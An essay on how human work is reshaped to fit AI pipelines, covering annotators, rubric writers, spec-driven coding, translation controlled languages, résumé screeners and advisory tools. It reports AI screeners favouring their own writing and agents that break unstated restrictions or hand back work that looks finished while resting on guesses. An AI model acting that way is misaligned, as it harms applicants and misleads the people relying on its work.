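# Shaping human work to fit automated systems: when advice becomes control

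## Pipelines with AI in the middle and people at both ends

A pipeline is a series of steps, each of which works on the output of the one before. In many pipelines, an AI system now carries out several consecutive steps in the middle, called the automated core, without a person checking between them. People do the steps on either side, called the human edges, where they supply the input and judge the output. Someone who writes instructions for the AI system works upstream (earlier in the pipeline), and someone who reviews its output works downstream (later).

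People at either end of the pipeline often work with an advisory tool, software that suggests how they should do or change their work but leaves them free to refuse. Examples include spelling checkers and software that suggests how to write, label or specify something so that later automated steps can use it.

The phrase "human in the loop" is too loose for these arrangements. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, classify them by who makes the decision. People may correct a video recommender, but the system still picks the videos. When software warns a physician that oral steroids may be a bad idea for her diabetic patient, the physician decides, and she can conclude that the pain matters more. A pipeline with an automated core and an advisory tool tends to contain both relations. The core determines what happens to a person's input, while the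 tool nominally leaves the person in charge of that input.

### Annotators, experts, engineers, applicants

Chatbot training is the best-known case. Developers want helpful answers, but nobody can write "helpful" as a formula for a computer to optimise, so they use people's preferences as a stand-in, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. An annotator reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers, to reproduce the annotators' picks. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of one means about a 73 per cent chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring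 answer. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

The annotators at the start of these pipelines do not choose between answers entirely freely. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people independently judged each sample in an open dataset, following written guidelines that asked those judging code to consider whether it had enough comments. Some annotators also get advice from software. In the project described in the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the latest reward models first ranked the answers to guide annotators, whose labels were then used to train a reward model.

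Picking the better of two answers gives little information about why it was better. A rubric, which lists the criteria an automatic grader uses to score an AI system's answers, gives more. The grader is usually a language model acting as a judge, which receives an answer and the criteria and returns a verdict. Such judges are cheaper and faster than people, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time on general chat. Specialist questions are harder. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), clinical specialists and language models compared the same answers. The models generally picked the same winner as the specialists but ranked the other systems differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the specialists, with an average correlation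 of 0.47, while the correlation for a panel of models voting together was slightly below zero.

Results like these are a reason to have experts spell out in a rubric what a good answer must contain. Rubrics can also supply the reward in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each question in medicine or science had a rubric of 7 to 20 items, marked as essential, important, optional or pitfall, and the model's reward was based on how its answer scored. A language model wrote those items from reference answers because rubrics by human experts were scarce. Human experts who do write rubrics often start from a machine's draft. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a language model wrote a first draft, experts reworked it, and reviewers sent back any criterion that fell short of the standard.

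Software engineers have moved to the two ends of the pipeline faster than most workers. A coding agent is an AI system that plans, changes, tests and debugs code across a whole project with little human intervention. In "spec-driven development", the agent builds from a written specification, usually with a plan and a task list. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found specification files in 73,030 public code repositories, almost all of them dating from 2025 or later. Writing the specification first is a fifty-year-old idea that mostly failed because it was too expensive. They argue that it has come back because agents can work from ordinary language, so the specification no longer has to be formal. Practitioners told them that agents behaved more reliably with a specification and that planning and review took more effort,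 so human work had shifted to the two ends.

Specifications for AI agents can need more exact wording than specifications for people. One engineer told Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, that their team writes "must" instead of "should" because an agent may treat "should" as optional. A colleague who is asked for a "fast" query will probably ask how fast, but an agent may assume an answer and return code that looks finished. Claudino and colleagues collected 40 practices for closing such gaps and released an add-on for agents that applies them, so the tool advises whoever writes the specification.

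Job applicants are in a weaker position than engineers, who can rerun an agent and see what went wrong. When an employer screens applications with a language model, the applicant writes a résumé, the model scores or sorts it, and a recruiter reads what gets through. The applicant usually sees neither the model nor its reasons, has one try, and is the one harmed by a misreading, including any caused by the model's biases. Vendors use this uncertainty to sell software that suggests résumé wording.

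### Why the middle steps go to AI together

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses an economic model to explain why each step in a pipeline need not go to whoever can do it at lower cost, person or machine, and so why people need not be scattered all along the pipeline. A step in the model can be manual, augmented (AI does it and a person checks the output) or automated (AI does it and the output goes straight into the next AI step). An AI chain is a run of consecutive AI steps in which a person checks only the last one, so there is one check per chain, however long the chain is. But each extra step adds a chance of failure, and a failure anywhere means another attempt at the whole chain.

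Suppose one attempt takes *t* minutes of a person's time for prompting and checking the last step, and the AI steps succeed independently with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ. An attempt succeeds with probability *q*₁ × … × *q*ₙ, and the average number of attempts is one divided by that product, so

expected human time = *t* ÷ (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ).

Demirer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a data scientist who defines a question (step 1), fetches data (2), runs an analysis (3), drafts a report (4) and presents it (5). Suppose, using made-up numbers, that fetching the data by hand takes 4 minutes, any AI attempt takes 5 minutes of prompting and checking, and each AI step succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

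| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 alone, by hand | 4 | 4.0 |
| Step 2 alone, by AI | 5 ÷ 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Step 2 by hand, then an AI chain of steps 3 and 4 | 4 + 5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.9) | 10.2 |
| AI chain of steps 2 to 4 | 5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) | 6.9 |

Step 2 should stay with the person if it is considered alone, but adding it to the AI's chain saves time. The chain of steps 3 and 4 takes 6.2 minutes, and including step 2 adds only 0.7, compared with 4 minutes by hand. The longer chain would still be faster if the AI failed at step 2 almost four times in ten. Putting a person in the middle takes even longer. If the data scientist did step 3 by hand, also in 4 minutes, steps 2 and 4 would each need their own check, and the total would be 15.1 minutes. This is why human work tends to end up at the start and end of a pipeline.

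If AI managed step 3 only one time in ten, however, the chain of steps 2 to 4 would take 62 minutes. A single very hard step "is going to undermine the entire operation", Peyman Shahidi, who helped develop the model, told Burnham in *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*. The order of the work matters for the same reason. A lecturer's research, slides and examples form one block of preparation that AI can take over whole, but a tutor does similar tasks between exchanges with a student, so AI can't take over a long run of them at once.

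The model's result depends largely on the assumptions that the final check is as quick for a long chain as for a short one and that it catches every failure. Someone reading a finished report may well not notice that the data came from the wrong table. If the check had to grow from 5 minutes to about 7.4 to cover the extra step, the longer chain in the example would lose its advantage. If the check stayed at 5 minutes and missed the error, part of the apparent saving would come from not having found the error yet.

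In the model, a step's success rate depends only on the quality of the AI and the difficulty of the step. In practice it also depends on the input, which the person upstream can change. If better input raised every step's success rate from 90 to 95 per cent, the three-step chain would take 5.8 minutes instead of 6.9, and a ten-step chain would take 8.4 instead of 14.3. Adjusting the human work that enters the automated core therefore saves more time when the core is longer, which strengthens the case for building tools that advise on the adjustment.

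### How far the evidence supports the model

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues took roughly 18,000 work tasks in 872 occupations from a US government database and matched them to records of which tasks people had used Anthropic's Claude for. They used GPT-5-mini, a language model, to put each occupation's tasks into a sensible order. They report three findings.

AI-executed tasks bunch together. The average run was 1.45 tasks long, far outside the range that a thousand random reshufflings of the tasks produced.

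AI tends to do a smaller share of an occupation's tasks when the tasks suited to it are scattered. Demirer and colleagues measured scattering by merging neighbouring AI-suitable tasks and dividing the number of tasks left by the original number. An occupation with five tasks, two of them suitable and adjacent, scores 4/5 = 0.8. Among occupations with the same share of suitable tasks, those scoring 0.1 higher had a share of AI-executed tasks 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower. The researchers found this with a broad definition of "suitable", but found no statistically significant effect with a strict one.

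When similar tasks occurred in different occupations, AI was also about 12 percentage points more likely to execute a task if it executed the one right before or after. The difference fell to between 4 and 6 points in comparisons within one family of occupations or one type of activity. In those narrower comparisons, whether AI executed a task two places away made practically no difference.

The data have obvious gaps. A language model guessed the order of the tasks, though ten other ways of prompting it gave similar results. The usage records cover only Claude, and about a thousand tasks count as manual only because Anthropic had withheld the details of the conversations. Demirer and colleagues make no causal claim. They also had to count checked and unchecked AI steps alike, which is a bigger problem given the purpose of their model. The data show that AI-executed tasks cluster, but not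 whether people skip the checks in between. The average run was 1.45 tasks long, so most runs were a single task. However, the usage records date from 2025, and a coding agent that plans, edits, tests and debugs in one go already chains four tasks.

This division of labour has not visibly reshaped employment so far, either. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) conclude from experiments that human work should move towards specifying, verifying and overseeing, but concede that there is little sign of this in field data. They cite payroll records for 25,000 Danish workers, which show that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours two years after adoption. Pipelines with an automated core are best documented in software and in AI development itself.

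### The clinicians and the checking tool

This case is invented, but its parts have real counterparts. A company trains a medical model to answer patients' questions. Forty clinicians write rubric criteria for each question. An automatic grader marks each criterion as met or unmet in the model's answers and adds up the points. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person intervenes between answering, grading and adjusting the model, so these steps are the automated core. The clinicians work at the upstream edge. At the downstream edge, a few colleagues read a sample of the trained model's answers before release.

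Before a criterion enters the rubric, a tool checks it and may suggest a rewording, which the clinician can accept, edit or dismiss. In one question, a man with chronic kidney disease asks what he can take for his back pain. A clinician writes, "The answer takes his kidneys into account." The tool marks this as vague and suggests, "The answer tells the patient to avoid ibuprofen." The second version will be much easier for the grader to apply, but it would also pass an answer that warns against ibuprofen and recommends naproxen, a related drug with the same risk to the kidneys.

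*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes a real process much like this one, for questions about office documents. Experts wrote the criteria, and a language model flagged those that were ambiguous, too broad or made of several claims. The flags only set the order of human review. An expert then kept, reworded, split, merged or deleted each flagged item, and a rubric typically took two or three rounds to settle. One criterion, "States downloads should be blocked", became a statement about sensitive documents on devices that break company rules. *Rubricon* (2026) automates more of the work, with a style guide that calls for clear, self-contained criteria limited to one requirement each. Experts may also adapt their writing when no tool suggests wording. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), developers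 showed experts how an automatic judge had applied their criteria, and the criteria became more descriptive during that review.

The hypothetical clinicians can ignore every suggestion, and the company can truthfully tell them so. Three questions remain. The first is what the advice should aim for when the wording that the grader applies most reliably is not quite what the clinician meant. The second is when the suggestions stop being advice, if a criterion that keeps its original wording tends to be graded badly or sent back. The third is how anyone would know if all forty clinicians came to write, and perhaps to think, a little more the way the tool suggests.

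## What it means for human work to fit an automated system

Human work fits an automated system to the extent that it lets the automated core produce what the person wanted. In the kidney example, the clinician wanted a model that keeps the patient away from drugs that could harm him, so the tool's sentence about ibuprofen may fit worse than the clinician's own vague one. Advice on making work "compatible" with an AI system can easily go wrong in this way, because "compatible" has at least four meanings.

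### Four meanings of "compatible"

Work can fit a system by being in a format the system can process. A criterion must be in the correct field, with its points entered as a number. Formatting mistakes usually show up at once, and the writer rarely has to give up anything she cares about to correct them.

Human work can fit an automated system by being complete and unambiguous. A grading criterion such as "The answer takes his kidneys into account" falls short because it doesn't specify whether a passing mention of kidney disease is enough or which drugs matter.

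Human work can fit an automated system by making the system's output checkable. If a criterion names the drugs that an answer must warn against, a grader can mark the answer and a colleague can check the grader's mark.

Lastly, work can resemble what the system happens to score highly. Suppose the grader gave higher marks to criteria phrased like its own output. A tool tuned on those marks would recommend that phrasing, and the suggestion would look the same on screen as a warning about a missing number.

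Good format, content and checkability help largely regardless of a particular system's preferences. No system can act on instructions that it cannot read or that leave out what the person wants, and people cannot correct a result unless they can tell that it is wrong. Whether resemblance helps, however, depends on whether the system's preferences match the person's purpose, which may vary between systems.

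Even the useful kinds can fail. A form with a single box for "main illness" makes a clinician leave out the second illness of a patient who has two, so the entry is correctly formatted but incomplete. The ibuprofen criterion is easy to check but doesn't cover naproxen. In both cases the writer has given up content for format or ease of checking, and the fix is to restore it. The criterion could read "The answer warns against ibuprofen, naproxen and similar anti-inflammatory painkillers", which is about as easy to mark as the tool's version and much closer to what the clinician meant.

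### Writing for translation machines

Manufacturers encountered these distinctions long before language models existed. A controlled language is an ordinary language with restrictions on its words, grammar and style, which make technical documents easier to understand or translate. The machinery maker Caterpillar had one in the 1970s. In the 1980s the European aerospace industry developed what is now Simplified Technical English, because airlines wanted maintenance manuals that non-native speakers could follow. Its 2025 edition has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words.

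Those rules were for human readers, but in the 1990s Caterpillar commissioned a stricter language to suit a machine. The company was producing over 100,000 new pages a year and wanted them in up to 35 languages (Hayes, Maxwell and Schmandt, 1996, *Controlled English Advantages for Translated and Original English Documents*). It chose the KANT translation system, which could translate accurately only if authors kept to a controlled vocabulary and grammar. *Controlled English for Knowledge-Based MT* (Mitamura and Nyberg, 1995) lists three kinds of constraint: on vocabulary, on sentence complexity, and on markup, the tags that label the parts of a document.

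The markup rules dealt with format, and most of the others dealt with ambiguity. *Controlled Language for Multilingual Machine Translation* (Mitamura, 1999) gives many examples. Wherever possible, a word had one meaning for each part of speech. Writers used "start" instead of "turn on", because "on" might be a preposition. They avoided phrases like "piece of glass and metal", because it is unclear whether "piece of" also applies to the metal.

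Few people can remember thousands of such restrictions, so Caterpillar's writers had a checker called ClearCheck, an early advisory tool. It flagged sentences that broke the rules and helped writers rewrite them. When a sentence had two permitted readings, it prompted the writer to choose one. The heading "Clean Filters", for instance, could be an instruction to clean filters or a name for filters that are clean. ClearCheck used the analysis software from KANT, the translation system, which guaranteed that KANT could parse any sentence that passed.

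Mitamura reports that the method reduced ambiguity in a test on about 750 sentences. The average number of grammatical analyses per sentence fell from 27.0 to 1.04 once the system had a restricted vocabulary and grammar and the author had resolved the remaining ambiguities. But this figure counts the analyses the software finds. The one that remains may not match what the author meant, and only the author can tell whether it does. Mitamura describes an author who writes "left and right sides", meaning the left side and the right side. The grammar allowed two nouns to be joined in this way but not two adjectives, so the checker took "left" as a noun, accepted the phrase as "the left, and the right sides", and sent that meaning on to translation.

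Hayes and colleagues, whose company helped build the system, acknowledge that the restrictions also made writers significantly less productive, a loss Caterpillar considered acceptable. The restrictions may have helped readers, though. Two American dealers who compared old documents with controlled versions preferred the shorter sentences and found text without pronouns easier to skim. Two dealers are a small sample, but their reasons are plausible for people who look things up in a manual rather than read it through.

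Caterpillar paid for both writing and translation, so it could weigh its writers' extra effort against the savings on translation. At other companies Hayes and colleagues approached, the department that wrote the manuals often did not pay for translating them, so it had no reason to slow down its writers. Those companies also had writers at several sites and could not promise that everyone would follow strict rules. For one of them, Diebold, the team designed a looser controlled English for use with human translators, who can resolve ambiguities from context and so allow writers more freedom. The team expected it to cut translation costs by about 25 per cent.

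### When the translator improved

Machine translation later improved too, and some of the advice went out of date. In *An in-depth analysis of the individual impact of controlled language rules*, Marzouk (2021) tested nine German writing rules one at a time. She took 216 sentences from user manuals, each breaking one rule, corrected each one, and ran both versions through five translation systems. Professional translators marked the errors, and other evaluators rated style and content.

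Earlier research had mostly tested whole sets of rules and found that they helped, for example by reducing the time people spent correcting translations. Marzouk's nine rules also helped on average, but the average hid differences between them: four helped, three did harm and two made no significant difference. Google Translate, the only neural system tested, produced the best translations with or without the rules, and a companion analysis of the same data found that its quality fell somewhat when the rules were applied. The study covered only one language pair, and the translations date from 2016. Even so, an author who had spent years learning the rules for older systems would have been adapting to software that was being replaced.

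Mitamura had hoped that a machine would one day rewrite the text itself and leave the author only to confirm the meaning. Language models can now do the rewriting, though not always to good effect. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward*, measure the benefit of a rewrite by its result:

benefit = quality of the translation made from the rewrite − quality of the translation made from the original.

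They judge both translations against the original text and a reference translation, so a rewrite earns no credit for replacing a hard sentence with an easy one that means something different. When they only told a small language model to simplify the text, paraphrase it or make it easier to translate, the main quality score fell for all six translation systems they tried. With one system built for translation, the score was 57.5 out of 100 without rewriting and 52.6 after simplification. The researchers then trained the small model with the benefit above as its reward, and the score with that system rose to 57.9. Gains with the other systems were also small. A separate automatic judge not used in the training also rated the translations as better.

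The formula is a reasonable test for any advisory tool. The advice "Write more simply" is a guess about what a particular automated core will do with simpler text. To check it, someone has to run both the original and the simplified text through the core and compare the results with what the person originally wanted.

### Code that suits people and machines

In software, there is some evidence that work that is easier for people is also easier for machines. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to refactor 5,000 Python files from programming competitions, which means improving the code's structure without changing what it does. The files came with tests, and if a test failed after the refactoring, the AI had broken the program.

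The researchers divided the files by CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 for how easily a person can understand code. The score falls when code contains known trouble spots, such as deeply nested conditions or functions that do too many things. Half of the files scored 9 or more ("healthy") and half scored less ("unhealthy"). The two Claude systems were expensive to run, so they worked on a sample of 1,000 files.

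| System | Broken programs, healthy code | Broken programs, unhealthy code | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19% | 28% | 31% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 36% | 47% | 24% |
| GLM-4 32B | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 59% | 25% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 54% | 63% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% | 17%, not significant |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 5% | 27%, not significant |

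All five medium-sized models broke healthy code less often than unhealthy code. The difference was not statistically significant for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model in the study, or for Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on the same model. Code quality may still affect their results. The estimated reductions in breakage are about as large as those for the weaker models, but they are based on fewer files and fewer failures, so they could be due to chance. Claude Code also broke little code partly because it mostly made small changes, such as renaming variables and tidying the layout.

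The study also compared CodeHealth with perplexity, which is low when code is close to what a language model would have predicted. The two measures had practically no relation to each other. CodeHealth was the better guide to which refactorings would fail, but still a weak one. Even with file length and perplexity added, simple prediction rules did only slightly better than chance at telling failures from successes in individual files.

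Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth metric, so the company gains from the conclusion that clean code prepares a business for AI. They have published their data and analysis, and they report results that do not help sell the product. A more serious limitation is that they compared different programs. A difficult problem may make code both tangled and hard to refactor, in which case cleaning up a given file would help less than the table suggests. The programs were also competition code, which is short, hastily written and unlike most commercial software. Still, a programmer who follows this kind of advice gets code that colleagues can read, so she loses little if it turns out to help the AI only slightly.

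### Cover letters that suit the screener

Hiring is a harder test of the claim that resemblance does not reliably help people. An applicant wants to pass the screening, and if the screening model rates a certain style more highly, imitating that style appears to be what she needs.

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, studied how much the choice of writing tool matters when every applicant uses one. They matched each of ten real job advertisements with fifty real CVs, half of them strong matches and half moderate ones. Eleven language models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate. Nine models then scored the applications from 1 to 10, seeing the CV alone, the letter alone or both. Each model scored each version four times, for a total of 414,000 evaluations.

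When the evaluators saw only the letters, they rated those by the most favoured writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, an average of 0.45 points above their own mean. Once they also saw the CV, the largest preference for any writer was 0.12 points. Qualifications mattered far more than the writing tool, since evaluators who saw only CVs rated the strong candidates 2.25 points above the moderate ones.

Small differences can still change who makes a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues had each evaluator rank the fifty candidates by CV and called the top 25 strong. Adding letters pushed about two strong candidates out of the top half even when everyone used the same writing model. In the worst pairing, the strong candidates used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, and the others used DeepSeek V3.2. That mismatch displaced about 1.8 more strong candidates, roughly doubling the number.

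The evaluators' scores depended most, by far, on how closely a letter matched the job advertisement, and next on how easy it was to read. A human recruiter might value both. A list of measurable features like these explained the scores almost as well as knowing which model had written the letter, so the evaluators were probably not responding to some hidden signature. This is the best defence of resemblance, because some of what looks like an arbitrary preference may be a preference for relevant, readable letters. But in that case the benefit comes from relevance and readability, which a tool can recommend directly.

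Whatever is left over makes poor advice. Evaluators rated letters by GPT-4o-mini 0.44 points above the mean when they saw only the letters, but 0.05 points below it when they also saw the CV. Evaluators also differed from one another, and applicants rarely know which one an employer uses. Because shortlists have a fixed number of places, a style that helps one applicant hurts another, and it stops helping once everyone adopts it. Pagan and colleagues cite research on Freelancer.com which found that widespread AI use made written applications less informative, and that employers hired high-ability workers 19 per cent less often as a result.

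The advantage looks much larger when some applicants write for themselves. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common, had language models write a new opening summary for each, and left the rest unchanged. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, the larger models still chose their own more often, by 67 to 82 percentage points. At 82 points, a model chooses its own summary about 91 times in 100. In a smaller test with human raters, the models tended to choose their own summaries even where the raters had judged the human ones better.

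In simulated hiring across 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own summaries. Each simulated pool contained two versions of five candidates, one with a human-written summary and one with an AI-written summary, and the model had to fill four places. This set-up magnifies small preferences because the two versions of a candidate differ only in wording. In the study by Pagan and colleagues, the qualifications varied and AI wrote all the letters. The models Xu and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are now old. Preferences between summaries by different models were weaker and inconsistent, and GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

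So advice to use an AI tool might well benefit an applicant who would otherwise write her own summary, for as long as the employer kept a screener with that preference. It would not help the employer, who wants the best candidate, or a stronger applicant who loses a place. The screener is an acceptance check, an automated step that accepts, rejects or scores human work, and it puts pressure on applicants to conform whether or not any tool advises them to.

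### The case for adapting the machine instead

All this advice is for people to adapt to the machine, and one could fairly object that the machine should adapt to them. A developer can improve a system once for all its users, whereas Caterpillar had to train about 150 authors and accept slower work from them. People's habits also outlast the systems they learned them for, as the translation rules did. And if a screening model favors its own prose, the obvious fix is to change the model, for instance by revising its instructions.

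The objection is largely right about format. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well models recognise what a user wants from a short message. Among the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean text, typing everything in lower case did not reduce accuracy, and leaving out punctuation made almost no difference. A tool that keeps reminding people to use capital letters in such messages therefore wastes their time.

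Typing errors do more harm. One model in that study lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as a newer model from the same family, although the older model had done better on clean text. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and irregular spacing lowered accuracy by several points even in the largest models it tested, including Claude Opus 4.5. *perturber* (2026), which presents a tool for altering test questions in this way, cites losses of up to 12 per cent. Stronger models have come out since. Software can also correct most spelling without the writer's help, so this too is mainly a problem to solve on the machine's side.

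Missing intent is different, because no amount of tolerance reveals what a person wanted but did not say. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks with complete instructions and made the goal, background information or restrictions vague or absent. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four agent programs, totaling 20,160 runs.

When the goal was unclear, the rate at which agents completed the task fell by 57.2 percentage points. This figure overstates how badly they coped, because some agents sensibly stopped to ask and nobody in the experiment answered them. Unclear restrictions were more worrying, because agents completed only 2.1 points fewer tasks than before, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73.0 points. One version of a scheduling task, for instance, left out the rule against opening protected material. An agent may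 not deserve blame for breaking a rule that nobody stated, but the person who had the rule in mind still gets back work that looks finished even though the rule was broken.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) classifies research agents by whether they ask about a gap in a request, state an assumption and carry on, or fail to notice the gap. Asking is the most promising way for a machine to adapt, and current models are fairly good at it. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks built from real freelance software jobs, each worth at least 4,000 dollars. The agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client who knew the full requirements, and then built the software without further help. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5 per cent on questions about what the client wanted, and its software passed every acceptance test in 67 tasks.

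Across the nine models in that study, those that understood the requirements better also delivered working software more often, with a correlation of 0.89. Understanding probably helps, although a generally stronger model would do better at both. But the agents could succeed only because someone had the answers to their questions, and real clients may not have them. *Asking What Matters* (2026) therefore considers both whether users can answer a question and how much the answer would help.

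An agent also has to notice that something is missing before it can ask about it. Huang and colleagues estimate that answers to the questions their agents asked would have let them complete much of the unfinished work but would have prevented few of the restriction violations. An agent has a reason to stop if it hasn't been told which file to produce, but it can finish the job without ever being told about a restriction. Advice to the person is most valuable here, and a useful tool would ask her what the system must not do before offering to polish her sentences.

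### What gets lost when work has to be readable by a system

Even good advice about content can do harm. The political scientist James Scott described the problem in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book about governments. Officials cannot tax or conscript people they cannot keep track of, so states introduced permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers. Scott called the result legibility. Such records leave out whatever officials have no use for, which causes trouble when people reshape the world to match the records. German foresters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries measured forests by the timber they held, then replanted them in even rows of a single species. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did worse because the clearing had removed the undergrowth, dead wood and variety of species that kept the soil healthy.

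A rubric is one such record. Unlike a list of forbidden drugs, the clinician's vague criterion covered dangers she had not listed, such as a painkiller that is safe for this patient only at a lower dose. If she also stops writing down concerns that a grader could not easily mark, the simplification has changed her work as well as the record.

The closest we have to a measurement of this loss comes from translation. In *Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models*, Ki and Carpuat (2025) tried 21 ways of rewriting English text before translation. They scored each rewrite on how easy it was to translate and on how well it kept the original meaning, which they judged by comparing the rewrite with a human translation. Rewrites that were easier to translate tended to keep less of the meaning, with correlations between the two scores of −0.48 for German, −0.66 for Russian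 and −0.52 for Chinese. The scoring method may partly explain this, because the measure of ease compared each translation with the rewritten text, so dropping a difficult phrase did not lower a rewrite's ease score.

The loss was not inevitable. Simplification improved the translations overall, and human evaluators found that the simplified texts largely kept their meaning. The researchers got the best results by choosing sentence by sentence, using a rewrite only where the estimated quality of its translation was higher than the original's. In the German test set, they left 360 of 1,557 passages unchanged.

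How much the clinician should give up depends partly on the grader. A weak grader may need the list of drugs, while a strong one might apply "takes his kidneys into account" sensibly, even to drugs that no list mentions, much as Diebold's human translators could work with looser rules than KANT could. She could also write both, with the general purpose first and then the known dangers. To choose between the versions, the company could have clinicians judge a set of answers, then see which wording leads the grader to catch more of the harmful ones.

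## What makes a tool advisory

In the invented medical example, the company tells its clinicians that they may dismiss any suggestion about their criteria. That alone doesn't make the tool advisory. A suggestion counts as advice if it meets four conditions:

1. The person can refuse it. A form that stays locked until the writer accepts the new wording fails here.
2. She knows that she can refuse it. She may not, if the "dismiss" option sits in a menu she never opens.
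3. Refusing takes little time or effort. A tool that demands a written reason for every dismissal makes acceptance the easy way out.
4. Nobody penalises her for the refusal itself, for instance by counting her dismissals before offering her more work.

Bad results after someone refuses a tool's advice are not always penalties for refusing. If a clinician keeps a vague criterion and the grader misapplies it, the problem comes from the vagueness, which would have been there without the tool. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether her colleagues would have sent the same wording back if the tool had never commented on it. If so, they are judging the work, but if they send it back because she overrode a warning, they are penalising the refusal.

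Dismissing a tool's suggestions can take more or less effort, and that effort adds up. Spending ten seconds to dismiss one suggestion is trivial, but dismissing three hundred at that rate takes fifty minutes.

### Counsel and command

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes made a similar distinction between counsel and command. Wording doesn't reliably distinguish them, because both can be phrased as "Do this", and he observed that people who may lawfully command often soften their orders into "the tune and phrase of counsel". Someone who commands gives no reason except his own will, while someone who counsels gives reasons based on the listener's benefit. The listener may have a duty to obey a command but cannot have a duty to follow counsel, because the harm of ignoring it is his own. If he promises to follow it, Hobbes adds, the counsel is "turned into the nature of a command". A contract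 that obliges annotators to accept a tool's suggestions would likewise turn those suggestions into commands, however politely they were worded.

Hobbes's distinction fits software less well where it depends on who benefits. The clinicians' tool rewords criteria so that the grader can apply them, and if a clinician ignores it, the harm falls on the company or on patients. By Hobbes's definition that is hardly counsel, though it isn't a command either. The four conditions leave out who benefits because a tool can be easy or hard to refuse whether it serves the company or the user. Who benefits does affect whether the advice deserves trust, and Hobbes's first requirement of a good counsellor was that his interests should not conflict with those of the person he advises.

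The legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished advice from binding decisions by how a person reasons with them. Someone who receives advice still weighs the considerations themselves. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz considers two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator's decision replaces the considerations he has already weighed, rather than being one more for them to weigh against the others. If they then acted on their own view of the case, there would have been no point in asking him.

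A clinician treats the warning "vague" as advice if she rereads her criterion and decides that it is clear enough. If she accepts the new wording because the tool proposed it, she treats the tool more like Raz's arbitrator. All four conditions may still hold in that case, because they establish only that she is free to use her judgement, not that she uses it. Raz thought this kind of deference makes sense when a person acts on the relevant reasons better by following someone else than by deciding for herself. The clinician may have such a reason to defer to the tool on how the grader reads a list, but not on which painkillers harm kidneys.

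### From comments to automatic acceptance

Advisory tools differ in how much of the work is finished before the advice appears and in what happens if the person ignores it.

| Form of advice | Work done before it appears | What refusing takes | Result if the person ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on finished work | All of it | Nothing | Her own version |
| Suggestion during the work | Part of it | Carrying on without it | Her own version |
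| Pre-filled answer | Little or none | Finding the fault and replacing the answer | The tool's version |
| Automatic acceptance unless refused | Anything from none to all | Noticing in time and objecting | The tool's version |

A comment on finished work comes after the writer has made up her mind. It draws her attention back to particular passages, and following it takes extra effort. A suggestion made during the work comes while she is still deciding what to say. It saves typing if she accepts it and interrupts her if she doesn't, and it may also shift the opinion she is about to write down.

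When a tool pre-fills an answer, the worker's task becomes checking an answer instead of producing one. Agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing means working out a better answer first. This is a particular worry when the answers are labels for training an AI system. With automatic acceptance, the worker need not even open the item, because the system treats no response as agreement.

The last two forms can produce very different results from the same advice and opinions. Suppose people consider 40 per cent of a tool's suggestions and agree with half of those. If the suggestions are comments, people adopt 20 per cent of them. If the tool applies every suggestion that nobody refuses, 80 per cent take effect, because people refuse only the 20 per cent they considered and disliked. An adoption rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which form the advice took.

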